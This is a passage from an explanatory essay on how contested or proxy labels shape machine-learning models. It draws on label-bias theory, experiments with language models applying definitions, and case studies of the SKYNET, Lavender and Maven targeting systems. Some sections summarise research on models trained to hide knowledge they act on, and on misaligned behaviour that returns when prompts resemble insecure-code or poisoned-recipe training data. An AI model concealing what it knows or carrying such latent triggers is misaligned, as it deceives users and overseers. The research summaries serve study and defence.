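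*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) shows how much the choice of labeling method can matter, using records of 2,676 comatose patients who had been resuscitated after cardiac arrest. Of these, 1,650 died after doctors withdrew life support, so nobody could know whether they would otherwise have recovered. Medical researchers commonly assume that the doctors were right and record "no recovery". A model trained on labels from this default rule may repeat the doctors' mistakes.

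The researchers compared ten ways of handling the unknown labels, some of which used the judgements of 38 experts. The resulting models performed similarly on patients whose outcomes were known. But for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance of more than 10%. Such a difference could affect whether doctors continue treatment, and the usual accuracy test would not reveal it. A follow-up, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), therefore evaluates patients with known outcomes separately from the rest, for whom it uses experts' estimates.

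### When extra information makes a model worse

Developers often give a model every piece of information they have, expecting it to ignore whatever is useless. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that this can backfire when the label is a proxy. Let *X* be the information already in the model and *Z* an extra feature. Compare the best prediction of the label from *X* alone with the best prediction from *X* and *Z* together, but judge both against the true outcome *Y*. Adding *Z* changes the mean squared error by

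*V* − 2*C*.

Here *V* is the amount of variation in the label that *Z* newly explains. It also equals the extra variation in the model's predictions, and it can't be negative. *C* is the average covariance between the new predictions and the true outcome among people with the same *X*, so it measures whether adding *Z* moves the predictions in the right direction. Adding *Z* reduces the error only if *C* is more than half of *V*. If *C* is zero or negative, adding *Z* increases the error whenever it changes the predictions at all.

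If the label and the true outcome are identical, *C* equals *V* and the error falls by *V*, which is why adding information normally helps. Adding information also helps if the label differs from the true outcome only by random error unrelated to the features, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove in their supplement.

A simpler test applies to a single feature that enters the prediction linearly. Developers should leave the feature out if, among people who are otherwise alike, its correlation with the label has the opposite sign from its correlation with the true outcome.

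Neighbourhood can fail this test in criminal risk assessment. Two people may have the same number of past arrests, though only one lives in a heavily policed area. If policing makes arrest more likely but where people live has little effect on how they behave, the person in the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences there lead to the same number of arrests. That person is therefore less likely to offend in future, but may still be more likely to be arrested.

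Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which every variable has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They set the effect of policing on arrests, the effect of behaviour on arrests, and the link between past and future behaviour all to 0.4. Predicting the average for everyone would give a root mean squared error of 1. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, their formulas give the following errors.

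| Outcome used to judge the model | Past arrests only | Past arrests and neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Future arrests | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Future offending | 0.99 | 1.07 |

Adding neighbourhood improves the model's predictions of arrests but makes its predictions of offending worse than a guess that ignores all the data. A developer who tested the model on arrest records would see only the improvement.

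The researchers then used 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. The data recorded re-arrests but not who had actually offended, so they simulated offending under a range of assumptions. Leaving out location gave better predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests. Including it gave better predictions if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. The researchers could not tell from the arrest data which assumption was correct.

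Health data let the researchers test models against a more direct measure of the true outcome. They trained two models to predict medical costs, using a synthetic dataset modelled on real patient records. One had 150 predictors, and the other had 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the model with 128 predictors selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

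Removing every feature connected with a disputed rule can make predictions worse, so the theorem does not imply that developers should do so. In the example of 100 deaths, using sex and age reduces the mean squared error against the supposed truth from 0.30 to 0.25, because the men really were more likely to have fought. Keeping these features still leaves the 25 civilians mislabelled.

### One set of labels, several constructs

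So far *Y* has stood for a single construct. When people dispute a category, each definition has its own *Y*, with its own values of *a* and *b*. The label equation holds for every definition. The error rates therefore depend on the definition, even though the labels and the model stay the same.

Suppose annotators apply Weinberg's definition of terrorism perfectly to 100 reports and label all of them "terrorism". Thirty of the reports describe attacks on soldiers, like the shooting of the general outside his home, and Schmid's definition excludes such attacks. A model that reproduces the labels is 100% accurate under Weinberg's definition and 70% accurate under Schmid's. For these 30 reports, *b* is 1 under Schmid's definition, although no annotator made a mistake.

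The dispute over the boat strikes is more extreme. If the critics are right that there is no armed conflict, nobody on the boats is a combatant, P(*Y* = 1 | *x*) is zero for all of them, and every "combatant" label is a false positive. Under the administration's definition, most of the same labels may be correct.

Li and colleagues call a mismatch between definitions a "construct gap" and distinguish it from measurement bias, in which the definition is right but the errors differ between groups. For example, pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, missed dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Both problems affect *a* and *b* in the equation, so knowing the error rates would not be enough to tell whether the institution had the facts wrong or used a different definition.

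Hand gives an example from banking in which an institution might change its own definition. Lenders commonly say that customers have defaulted when they fall three months behind on repayments, but four months would also be reasonable. A lender that changes its definition can relabel its past customers and train a new model only if it kept the number of months each customer was behind, not just the label "default".

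Combining labels from institutions with different definitions can also make a model's predictions misleading. Suppose half of a model's training labels come from an agency that uses Weinberg's definition and half from one that uses Schmid's, and the model isn't told which agency each label came from. For reports like the one about the general, half of the labels are "terrorism", so the model's best prediction is 50%. A user might think the facts are uncertain, even though both agencies agree about who died and how.

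## What a language model learns: the definition, the word or the institution

A classifier that uses only sex and age starts with no information about what "militant" means, so its developers could call the category "1" and get the same results. A language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, has already been trained on many uses of such words. The enormous collection of text used in this first stage, called pretraining, includes "terrorist" in news reports, laws, propaganda and arguments about who deserves the name. Developers may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as an agency's labelled reports. Later, a user may put a definition in the prompt.

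These sources can conflict. Suppose a user supplies Schmid's definition of terrorism and asks whether the report of the general shot outside his home describes terrorism. The model may apply the stated rule, so its answer should change if the rule changes but not if the rule is only reworded or the category renamed. It may instead use the meaning of "terrorism" it learned in pretraining, in which case the supplied definition should make little difference. Or it may predict what a particular institution would say, including the institution's unwritten habits, such as recording unidentified victims as soldiers. A model could also combine these, for example by applying the rule where it is clear and using its own sense of the word elsewhere.

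### Changing the definition in the prompt

Mamaev and colleagues tested whether the definition in a prompt affects the labels. They collected 25 definitions from published studies and codebooks, the documents that tell annotators how to apply each category. Five defined protest, and four each defined assassination, terrorism, hate speech, fake news and climate contrarianism (disputing mainstream climate science). Three models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5, labelled the same texts under each definition, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The models could answer "include", "exclude" or, if the text lacked a fact the definition requires, "indeterminate".

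Let *y*(*u*, *d*) be the label that a model gives text *u* under definition *d*. The disagreement rate for two definitions is

δ(*d*, *d*′) = (1/*N*) · Σ 1[*y*(*u*, *d*) ≠ *y*(*u*, *d*′)].

The sum runs over the *N* texts that the model labelled under both definitions, and the bracketed term is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. Definition sensitivity is the average of this rate over every pair of rival definitions of a concept. There are ten pairs for protest and six for each other concept.

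A language model may also change its answer just because someone rewords the prompt. The researchers therefore wrote two paraphrases each for seven of the definitions, keeping the rules the same, which brought the total to 39 prompts. The paraphrase floor is the average disagreement between different wordings of the same definition.

| Concept | Model | Definition sensitivity | Paraphrase floor | Ratio |
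|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | Gemma | 41.1% | 13.8% | 3.0 |
| Terrorism | Qwen | 22.1% | 10.9% | 2.0 |
| Terrorism | Sonnet | 38.8% | 13.9% | 2.8 |
| Protest | Gemma | 39.5% | 5.6% | 7.0 |
| Protest | Qwen | 44.1% | 8.7% | 5.1 |
| Protest | Sonnet | 47.1% | 12.0% | 3.9 |

Definition sensitivity was 1.8 to 7.0 times the floor for all six concepts in all three models. If the models had ignored the definitions and used only their own sense of each word, the two should have been about equal. Schmid's and Weinberg's definitions of terrorism were the furthest apart, and swapping one for the other changed 58.1% of Gemma's labels, 52.3% of Sonnet's and 27.0% of Qwen's.

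The models' stated reasons also suggest that they used the rules. In one report, about a dozen people outside a high school asked a school board member to resign. All three models counted this as a protest under a definition that requires at least three participants. They rejected it under a definition that requires at least 50, and gave that minimum as the reason.

A revised codebook provides more direct evidence. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, included labour strikes in the 2021 edition of its codebook but not in the 2024 edition. Under the newer edition, the share of texts that Gemma labelled as protests fell from 68.6% to 61.3%, and Qwen's share fell from 66.1% to 57.6%. Gemma changed 264 labels from "include" to "exclude" and only 10 the other way. If it had merely been sensitive to wording, it would probably have made changes in both directions.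 Sonnet's share fell only from 72.0% to 70.3%, although it switched 309 texts to "exclude" and 14 back. It must therefore have moved about 240 more texts from "indeterminate" to "include" than from "include" to "indeterminate", which a stricter rule does not explain.

The models did not apply the rules perfectly. Two definitions of assassination differed only in that the stricter one required the victim to die, so any text that met the stricter definition also met the looser one. But between 4.5% and 9.6% of the texts that a model included under the stricter definition did not get the same label under the looser one.

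The size of these effects depends on the texts as well as the models. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline articles about protests and assassinations, and reused the assassination articles for terrorism. They drew the hate-speech texts at random. Changing the definition of hate speech altered on average between 2.9% and 5.0% of the labels, depending on the model, but no model labelled more than 3.3% of the texts as hate speech under any definition, which limited how many labels could change.

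The study's highest figure, 61.0% for Sonnet on fake news, is misleading. The texts were single-sentence claims and lacked the facts about a news outlet that some definitions require. Sonnet received them in batches of up to 50 and tended to give a whole batch the same label. Under one wording, it labelled four of the twelve batches "indeterminate" and the rest "exclude". Rerunning one of those four with the same prompt changed all 50 labels to "exclude". The 600 texts therefore provide little more evidence than twelve would.

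Gemma answered "indeterminate" for between 17.1% and 71.2% of the terrorism texts, depending on the definition. A dataset with only two categories needs a default rule for assigning these texts to one of them, and the choice of default could change Gemma's count far more than the choice among the four definitions did.

Mamaev and colleagues had no correct labels to compare with the models' answers, so they measured whether definitions matter but not whether the models applied them accurately. All the definitions had been published, and a model might have learned in pretraining how a well-known database uses its own definition. Most importantly for institutional records, they changed only the prompt, so their results do not show what a model learns when developers train it on labels made under a disputed rule.

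### Codebooks and category names

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a definition conflicts with the usual meaning of the category's name. In the study, four small open models classified what one political actor had done to another. Under its codebook, an activist who announces a hunger strike is making a threat, one who carries it out is protesting, and one who ends it is yielding.

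The models averaged a macro-F1 of 0.457 when given only the category names. This score runs from 0 to 1, penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and gives each category equal weight. Adding short definitions raised the average to 0.574, and adding examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. But reversing the order of the entries in the fullest codebook changed 21.2% of the answers, even though accuracy stayed at about 62%.

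He and colleagues then shuffled the names, so that the definition of protest, for example, had the name "mobilize". A model that followed the definitions would have answered "mobilize" for the hunger strike. Scores on this test were very low, between 0.064 and 0.191. He and colleagues warn that the test cannot separate the effect of the names' familiar meanings from that of contradictory guidance, because the prompts still used some of the original names in the instructions and definitions. When they replaced the names with placeholders such as "LABEL_1", models with access to the definitions scored between 0.519 and 0.625, so they could use a definition without help from its name.

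In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) tested whether models follow a codebook's instructions. They added a note to a codebook on political violence in Pakistan saying that a category did not apply if the document discussed an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the documents. A model that followed the codebook would reject the category only when both additions were present. The two models they tested did poorly. With another codebook, one of them suggested "welfare positive" for a statement supporting education funding, although that category's definition excluded education.

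The models in these two studies had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The Gemma and Qwen models in the study by Mamaev and colleagues were newer and had about 30 billion, which may be why they responded more consistently to definitions.

When a definition doesn't settle a case, even a capable model has to rely on something else. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) compared six definitions of content-safety categories, four of them from published taxonomies, by having GPT-5.4 apply each one to the same 392 conversations. The labels differed between definitions on only 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000 for hate speech, but on 209 to 587 per 1,000 for non-violent crime. Non-violent crime can include anything from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing, and a short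 definition rarely specifies which crimes belong.

Berlin and Swanda, of the technology company Cisco, argue that models fill such gaps from their training. They wrote much longer definitions, with rulings on borderline cases, and tested them on real chatbot conversations. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about the user's intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations when given a one-paragraph definition of harassment, but in only 0.4 when given one of more than 300 lines. This supports the mixed account, in which a model applies explicit rules and uses its own sense of the category where the rules don't cover a case.

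People also have difficulty applying a definition as written. Three human annotators with the full definition of non-violent crime disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, while three language models disagreed on 84. Berlin and Swanda found that the human annotators often flagged alarming language without working through the written criteria. A human-labelled archive may therefore reflect the annotators' own sense of a word even if the institution had a detailed rule. Agreement among annotators, whether human or model, does not show that Cisco drew the definition's boundaries in the right places.

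### Labels learned in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning makes it harder to tell whether a model has learned a rule or the habits of the people who applied it. Halterman and Keith fine-tuned one of their models on about 21,000 reports of violence in Pakistan that human coders had labeled, and its F1 score rose from 0.53 to 0.82. Each training example contained the codebook, a report and its label. Because the codebook never changed, the model could have improved by following it more closely or by ignoring it and imitating the coders. To find out which, Halterman and Keith would have to give the fine-tuned model a different codebook, but they report its score only with the original.

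An earlier experiment shows that a model can learn one labeller's mistakes without losing the right answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to follow a flawed rule when it contained "Bob". For one set of reviews, Bob's rule was to label a review positive if it contained any of 2,000 listed positive words. This is a deeming rule, like Meta's treatment of "shaheed" as praise.

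The researchers then looked for the correct answers inside the models using probes, simple classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes while processing a text. They trained the probes on prompts containing "Alice" and tested them on prompts containing "Bob". The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between Bob's unreliable answers and Alice's correct ones, and 75% when they trained the probes only on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. The correct answer was easiest to find in the middle layers of the network. Probes on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answer instead.

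Changing a name was enough to change the quirky models' answers, which fits the idea that a language model can predict what a particular labeller would say. But an institution's archive usually contains only its own labels, the equivalent of Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues also included correct answers under Alice's name, which trained the models to distinguish the two. Without such a contrast, fine-tuning might or might not change the model's general understanding of the category more.

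Their questions also had right answers. If a casualty report contains no evidence about whether an unidentified man was a fighter, a probe cannot recover that fact from the model. In the case of the general, a probe might detect that the model represents the victim as a soldier. Whether the probe then output "terrorism" would depend on the definition the researchers used to label its training examples.

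Later studies extended this search for hidden knowledge. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to act on information, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. The most effective way to recover the information was to write the beginning of a model's reply and let the model continue. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a second persona inside a model to reveal what the model knows. *MechELK* (2026) reports finding hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. These methods could help with factual errors, but are less helpful when people agree on the facts and dispute the rule.

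### Naming the rule during training

In 2025 two groups independently developed inoculation prompting to make a model learn less of an unwanted behaviour from its training data. Developers add a description of the behaviour to the training prompts and leave it out when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions without that instruction in English, though it still often used capitals. They propose that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

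The experiment closest to training on a disputed labelling rule is in *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using a selection in which every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 2 or less. The model learned to rely on ambiance and did badly on a test set with the opposite pattern. When the researchers stated the pattern in the training prompts, the best wording restored most of the lost accuracy. Using statements about food or shoe size instead worked much less well.

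A developer using Meta's old moderation decisions could try something similar. The training prompt might state that reviewers had to treat "shaheed" as praise of a designated person, and the developer would later remove that statement. But the restaurant scores were genuine ratings, and the researchers created the misleading pattern by choosing which reviews to include. Under Meta's old rule, the labels for the affected posts contained no information about whether each post was really praise. Even if inoculation worked, the model would have to judge those posts using other examples or its own sense of "praise" from pretraining. Inoculation would not teach it the rule that Meta adopted in 2024.

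Developers might also be able to name the institution instead of the rule. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" answers in Spanish, then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" to the training prompts worked about as well as naming Spanish, but "You are Alice" was less effective than naming capitals. An instruction such as "Label this death as the Pentagon would" might therefore work if the model already associated the Pentagon with the rule, though the result for Alice suggests that developers could not rely on this.

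Inoculation also requires developers to know about the problem in advance. If nobody tells them that an agency recorded unidentified men as militants, they cannot mention it in the prompt. The prompt's wording matters too. In the restaurant experiment, Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly a prompt produced the bias before training, the better it tended to prevent the model from learning it (a correlation of 0.90). *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) examines traits that inoculation prompts are poorly suited to because a prompt cannot easily produce them in the original model. An obscure counting rule could be one of these traits.

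### When the old behaviour returns

Inoculation can leave the unwanted behaviour in place under certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that learned a narrow harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and then became harmful in unrelated conversations. Inoculation prompting removed this wider problem on standard tests, but the problem came back when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even if it meant the opposite. Tan and colleagues had earlier found that the instruction "You write secure code" could bring back harmful answers in a model trained on insecure code.

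Adding good examples to the training data had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no harmful answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The models passed standard tests but still gave harmful answers to prompts with features of the coding data.

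Researchers have tried to reduce these effects. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaced an ordinary description with an invented word, but the harmful behaviour still often reappeared when a prompt contained the word, even when the prompt negated it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) had more success by keeping the inoculation prompt on only some training examples and giving others neutral prompts. On average across six experiments, the models retained more of the wanted behaviour and showed less of the unwanted behaviour, though the results varied.

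If institutional labels work the same way, a model retrained after a rule change could apply the new rule to most prompts and the old one to text formatted like the original records. This is speculation, because the experiments used artificial flaws or plainly harmful behaviour. None of them tested whether inoculation changes the definition a model follows after fine-tuning on a contested real-world label. Halterman and Keith used the closest data, real records of political violence, but did not compare rival definitions after fine-tuning.

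Researchers could test directly what a model learns by fine-tuning two copies of it on the same news reports, one with labels made under Weinberg's definition of terrorism and the other with labels made under Schmid's. They would then put each definition in the prompt and ask both copies whether new attacks on soldiers were terrorism. If the answers changed with the prompt, the copies would be following the stated definition. If each copy kept to the labels from its own training, the institution's labeling practice would have had more influence than the stated definition. If both copies gave the same answers under either definition, they would most likely be relying on the sense of the word the model had before fine-tuning.

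## Models tested against, and retrained on, the institution's own records

An experiment like that needs labels made under a rival definition, and most institutions only have labels made under their own. *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (Vasquez, 2026) uses the term "circular evaluation" for testing a model against labels that rest on the same assumptions as its training labels.

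Vasquez trained models to assign subjects to documents in the US Department of Energy's research archive. For broad subjects, the models' F1 score was about 0.64 against the archive's own labels and 0.37 against 1,000 records that Vasquez had checked by hand. For narrow topics, it fell from about 0.54 to 0.03, partly because Vasquez scored the hand-checked records more strictly. Nobody else checked the hand-made labels, so they may reflect one person's view of what belongs under each subject. Vasquez treats a score of 0.95 on PubMed, a database of medical papers, as reliable because expert curators label it, but the training and test labels there also came from one institution.

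### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

Intelligence agencies rarely publish tests of their models, but Edward Snowden leaked slides describing one by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the slides, dated 5 June 2012. SKYNET was a program for finding the couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The analysts had records from about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan and looked for phones whose users travelled and made calls as known couriers did.

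For positive examples, the NSA used seven pairs of phone and SIM numbers that it attributed to couriers. For negative examples, it took 100,000 phones at random and assumed that their owners were "nontargets", so anyone the agency knew nothing about counted as innocent. The assumption was reasonable, since very few people are couriers.

The analysts trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on six of the seven pairs, checked whether it could find the seventh, and repeated this for each pair. With the cutoff set so that the model missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. A simpler method, which compared each phone with the couriers' average behaviour, had wrongly flagged at least 20%.

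To find more positive examples, the analysts then searched the agency's own intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in the matching reports, and kept the numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. After they added these to the training data, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

| Method | False-alarm rate when missing half the couriers | Same rate among 55 million phones | Already monitored, top 100 | Already monitored, top 500 |
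|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.13 expected | 0.64 expected |
| Random forest, seven courier pairs | 0.18% | 99,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Random forest, with phones from reports added | 0.008% | 4,400 | 6 | 21 |

If each phone had a different owner, the two models would wrongly flag about 99,000 and 4,400 people. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* gives the first figure. The analysts examined only the highest-ranked phones, and the slides do not suggest that the agency acted on everyone above the cutoff. But when the people sought are rare, most of the phones a model flags can be false alarms even if its false-alarm rate is low. If 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, each model would find 500 of them. Those 500 would be about one in every 200 phones flagged by the first model and one in ten flagged by the second.

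The second model's labels are less trustworthy, however. A phone number can appear in a report about couriers because it belongs to a courier, a courier's relative or a shop that the courier once called. The analysts also selected these phones partly for their travel patterns, then trained a model that uses travel to recognize couriers. The model may therefore have partly learned the analysts' idea of how couriers travel. The slides do not show whether the second test counted the added phones as couriers. If it did, the analysts had made the test easier by choosing phones that fitted their expectations.

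Mean reciprocal rank, another measure in the slides, fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14 when the analysts added these phones. They calculated it by dividing 1 by the rank of each courier in the test and averaging the results, so a higher figure is better. The closing slide lists the improved false-alarm rate of 0.008% with a mean reciprocal rank of "~1/10", which matches the model without the added phones.

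Seven pairs are also too few to measure the miss rate well. If a model finds four of seven couriers, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share it would find in general runs from 18% to 90%. Even that interval assumes the seven were typical, but presumably only certain kinds of courier had come to the agency's attention.

Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, quoted by Popular Science, objected that the assessment would be worthless if the NSA had used the same records for training and testing. According to the slides, the analysts left each courier out of training before trying to find that courier, which partly answers the objection. But the NSA itself had identified all seven as couriers. Leaving one out tests whether it resembles the other six, and the results would be just as good if the agency had misidentified all seven in the same way.

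### Earlier suspicion as the test of success

The analysts next ran the model on all 55 million phones and found that the agency was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-ranked ones, about 33 times as many as random choice would give. They wrote that this led them to believe they were "on the right track".

The result shows that the model could find people like those the NSA already suspected. Those suspects were not necessarily couriers, because the agency monitored people for many reasons. According to The Intercept (2015), the visible part of the list included alleged members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's intelligence service, and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist".

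The 479 unmonitored phones did not count against the model either. According to the next slide, the analysts had "discovered many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns". "Untasked selectors" were phones the agency was not yet monitoring. Phones already under surveillance were treated as evidence that the model worked, and any others could be new leads. The agency would have had to investigate those leads to find out which were wrong.

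The highest-ranked phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide shows Zaidan's photograph and terrorist watch-list number and describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and spent years reporting on al-Qaeda and the Taliban, and that work could easily involve the same patterns of travel and phone calls as a courier's.

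As The Intercept points out, the watch-list number suggests that the government suspected Zaidan before SKYNET scored his phone. His high score therefore looked like a success. If the earlier suspicion was mistaken, the program reproduced the mistake and the analysts treated it as evidence that the program worked.

The slides contain no evidence for labeling Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda, and the NSA declined to explain the label. The agency may have had false information, which would make the label a factual error, or it may have counted frequent contact with al-Qaeda's leaders as membership, which would be a deeming rule. Nobody outside the government can tell which happened.

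No public record shows which strikes, if any, followed from SKYNET's scores. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records such as who called whom and from where, but he did not name a program in that remark. Zaidan later sued the US government. He believed that SKYNET's identification of him had put him on a list of people the US could kill, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Zaidan v. Trump*. In 2018 the judge agreed with the government that Zaidan had not alleged a link between the program and that list, Courthouse News reported. The ruling was about whether he could sue and did not establish how the government used the scores.

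### Lavender and the "Hamas operative"

The best-known claims about contested labels in a targeting system concern Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza. In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), six Israeli intelligence officers said the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and marked as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. Lavender learned from data about people the army already considered members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

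A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, whom the source did not consider militants. The source also worried that a model trained on how these workers communicate might give high scores to other civilians who use their phones in a similar way. If only fighters count as operatives, *b* in the label equation is high for these workers, and the model extends the error to people who resemble them.

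Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit. It believes the tool in the presentation was Lavender or used the same technology. The tool learned from a set of suspected militants and a much larger set of unlabelled people. As with SKYNET's random phones, nobody had established who the unlabelled people were. Human Rights Watch objects that the laws of war require an army to presume that a person is a civilian. It argues that a suspicion score can replace this presumption with guesswork. It also notes that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups". If the army used similarly broad definitions to train Lavender, its target list could include more civilians.

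The army approved Lavender's widespread use about two weeks into the war, according to +972 Magazine's sources. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender selected and judged it 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), based on the same officers' testimony, reports that Unit 8200, which had also developed Lavender, reached this figure after checking the system's predictions.

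This check was better than testing on stored labels alone, because people examined new cases. But "affiliation with Hamas" could include a police officer or a civil defence worker employed by Gaza's government. +972 Magazine nevertheless takes the result to mean that 10% of the targets did not belong to Hamas's military wing. For example, if the staff judged 270 of 300 people to be affiliated with Hamas, and 60 of those 270 were police officers or civil defence workers, Lavender's accuracy would be 90% under the broad definition and 70% under a definition that included only fighters. The sources did not report how many police officers or civil defence workers were in the sample.

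The 90% accuracy figure also applied only to the settings in use when the staff took the sample. A senior officer said that on days without targets, the army attacked people with lower scores. Lowering the cutoff normally produces more errors. The same officer said that the number of targets depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is", and that a broader definition included police officers and civil defence personnel. At 90% accuracy, 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked, but that rate may not have held when the list was longest.

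The sources said that after the approval, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, confirming only that the target was male. That check could catch some mistakes involving women but could not distinguish a civilian man from a fighter.

The IDF denies much of this account. In *IDF Response as Sent to the Guardian*, it says that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and says analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. But +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which a Unit 8200 commander described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The commander said the unit ranked the results and set a threshold, though people made the final decisions.

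The lecture makes it hard to accept that the army had no such predictive tool, but it does not show whose data trained Lavender. The claim about civil defence workers rests on an anonymous source. As RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues, outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the army's systems.

### A detection at Barisha

Errors can also enter the record after a model has worked correctly. The Pentagon's Project Maven uses computer-vision models trained on drone footage and other images to detect vehicles, people and other objects. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Katrina Manson's 2026 book about the program revealed that Maven had contributed to a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019.

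US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most surveillance was focused there. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

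Maven correctly detected a vehicle. People then decided that it was a threat, and later decided how to treat the claim that its passengers were civilians. The detection would count as a success in a test of vehicle detection, and a review of the strike that relied on the military's decision would find no confirmed civilian harm.

No public document shows a military using casualty tallies from its strikes as training labels. The NSA's slides show that it trained a model on its own intelligence reports, and +972 Magazine's sources say that the Israeli army used data about suspected operatives. It is plausible that militaries also train models on casualty records, because developers often use whatever records they have, but this is an inference.

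### How predictions become new labels

When an institution acts on a model's predictions, it affects which events it will observe and record. If it later retrains the model on those records, the earlier predictions influence what the model learns next.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated this for drug crime in Oakland, California. They used an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold software to predict where crime would occur. In the algorithm, a recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate in the same area, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. Each day, the algorithm selects the areas with the highest predicted rates for extra police attention.

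To estimate drug use without relying on police data, Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly across the city, but two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Using the 2011 police records, the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were similar.

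Lum and Isaac got this first result from the existing records. To simulate feedback, they assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The gap between the predicted crime rates in targeted and other areas then kept growing, because the extra policing added more crimes from the targeted areas to the data.

The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not examine predictions from a police force using the software. Oakland's police had considered PredPol but turned it down, according to Motherboard. The survey also estimated drug use by where people lived, but some drug crimes, especially sales, happen elsewhere. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely to occur near home. It adds that the feedback result does not depend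 on these estimates, because even representative crime records would become unrepresentative once the algorithm directed patrols and police found extra crime in the areas they were sent to.

### Two neighbourhoods in an urn

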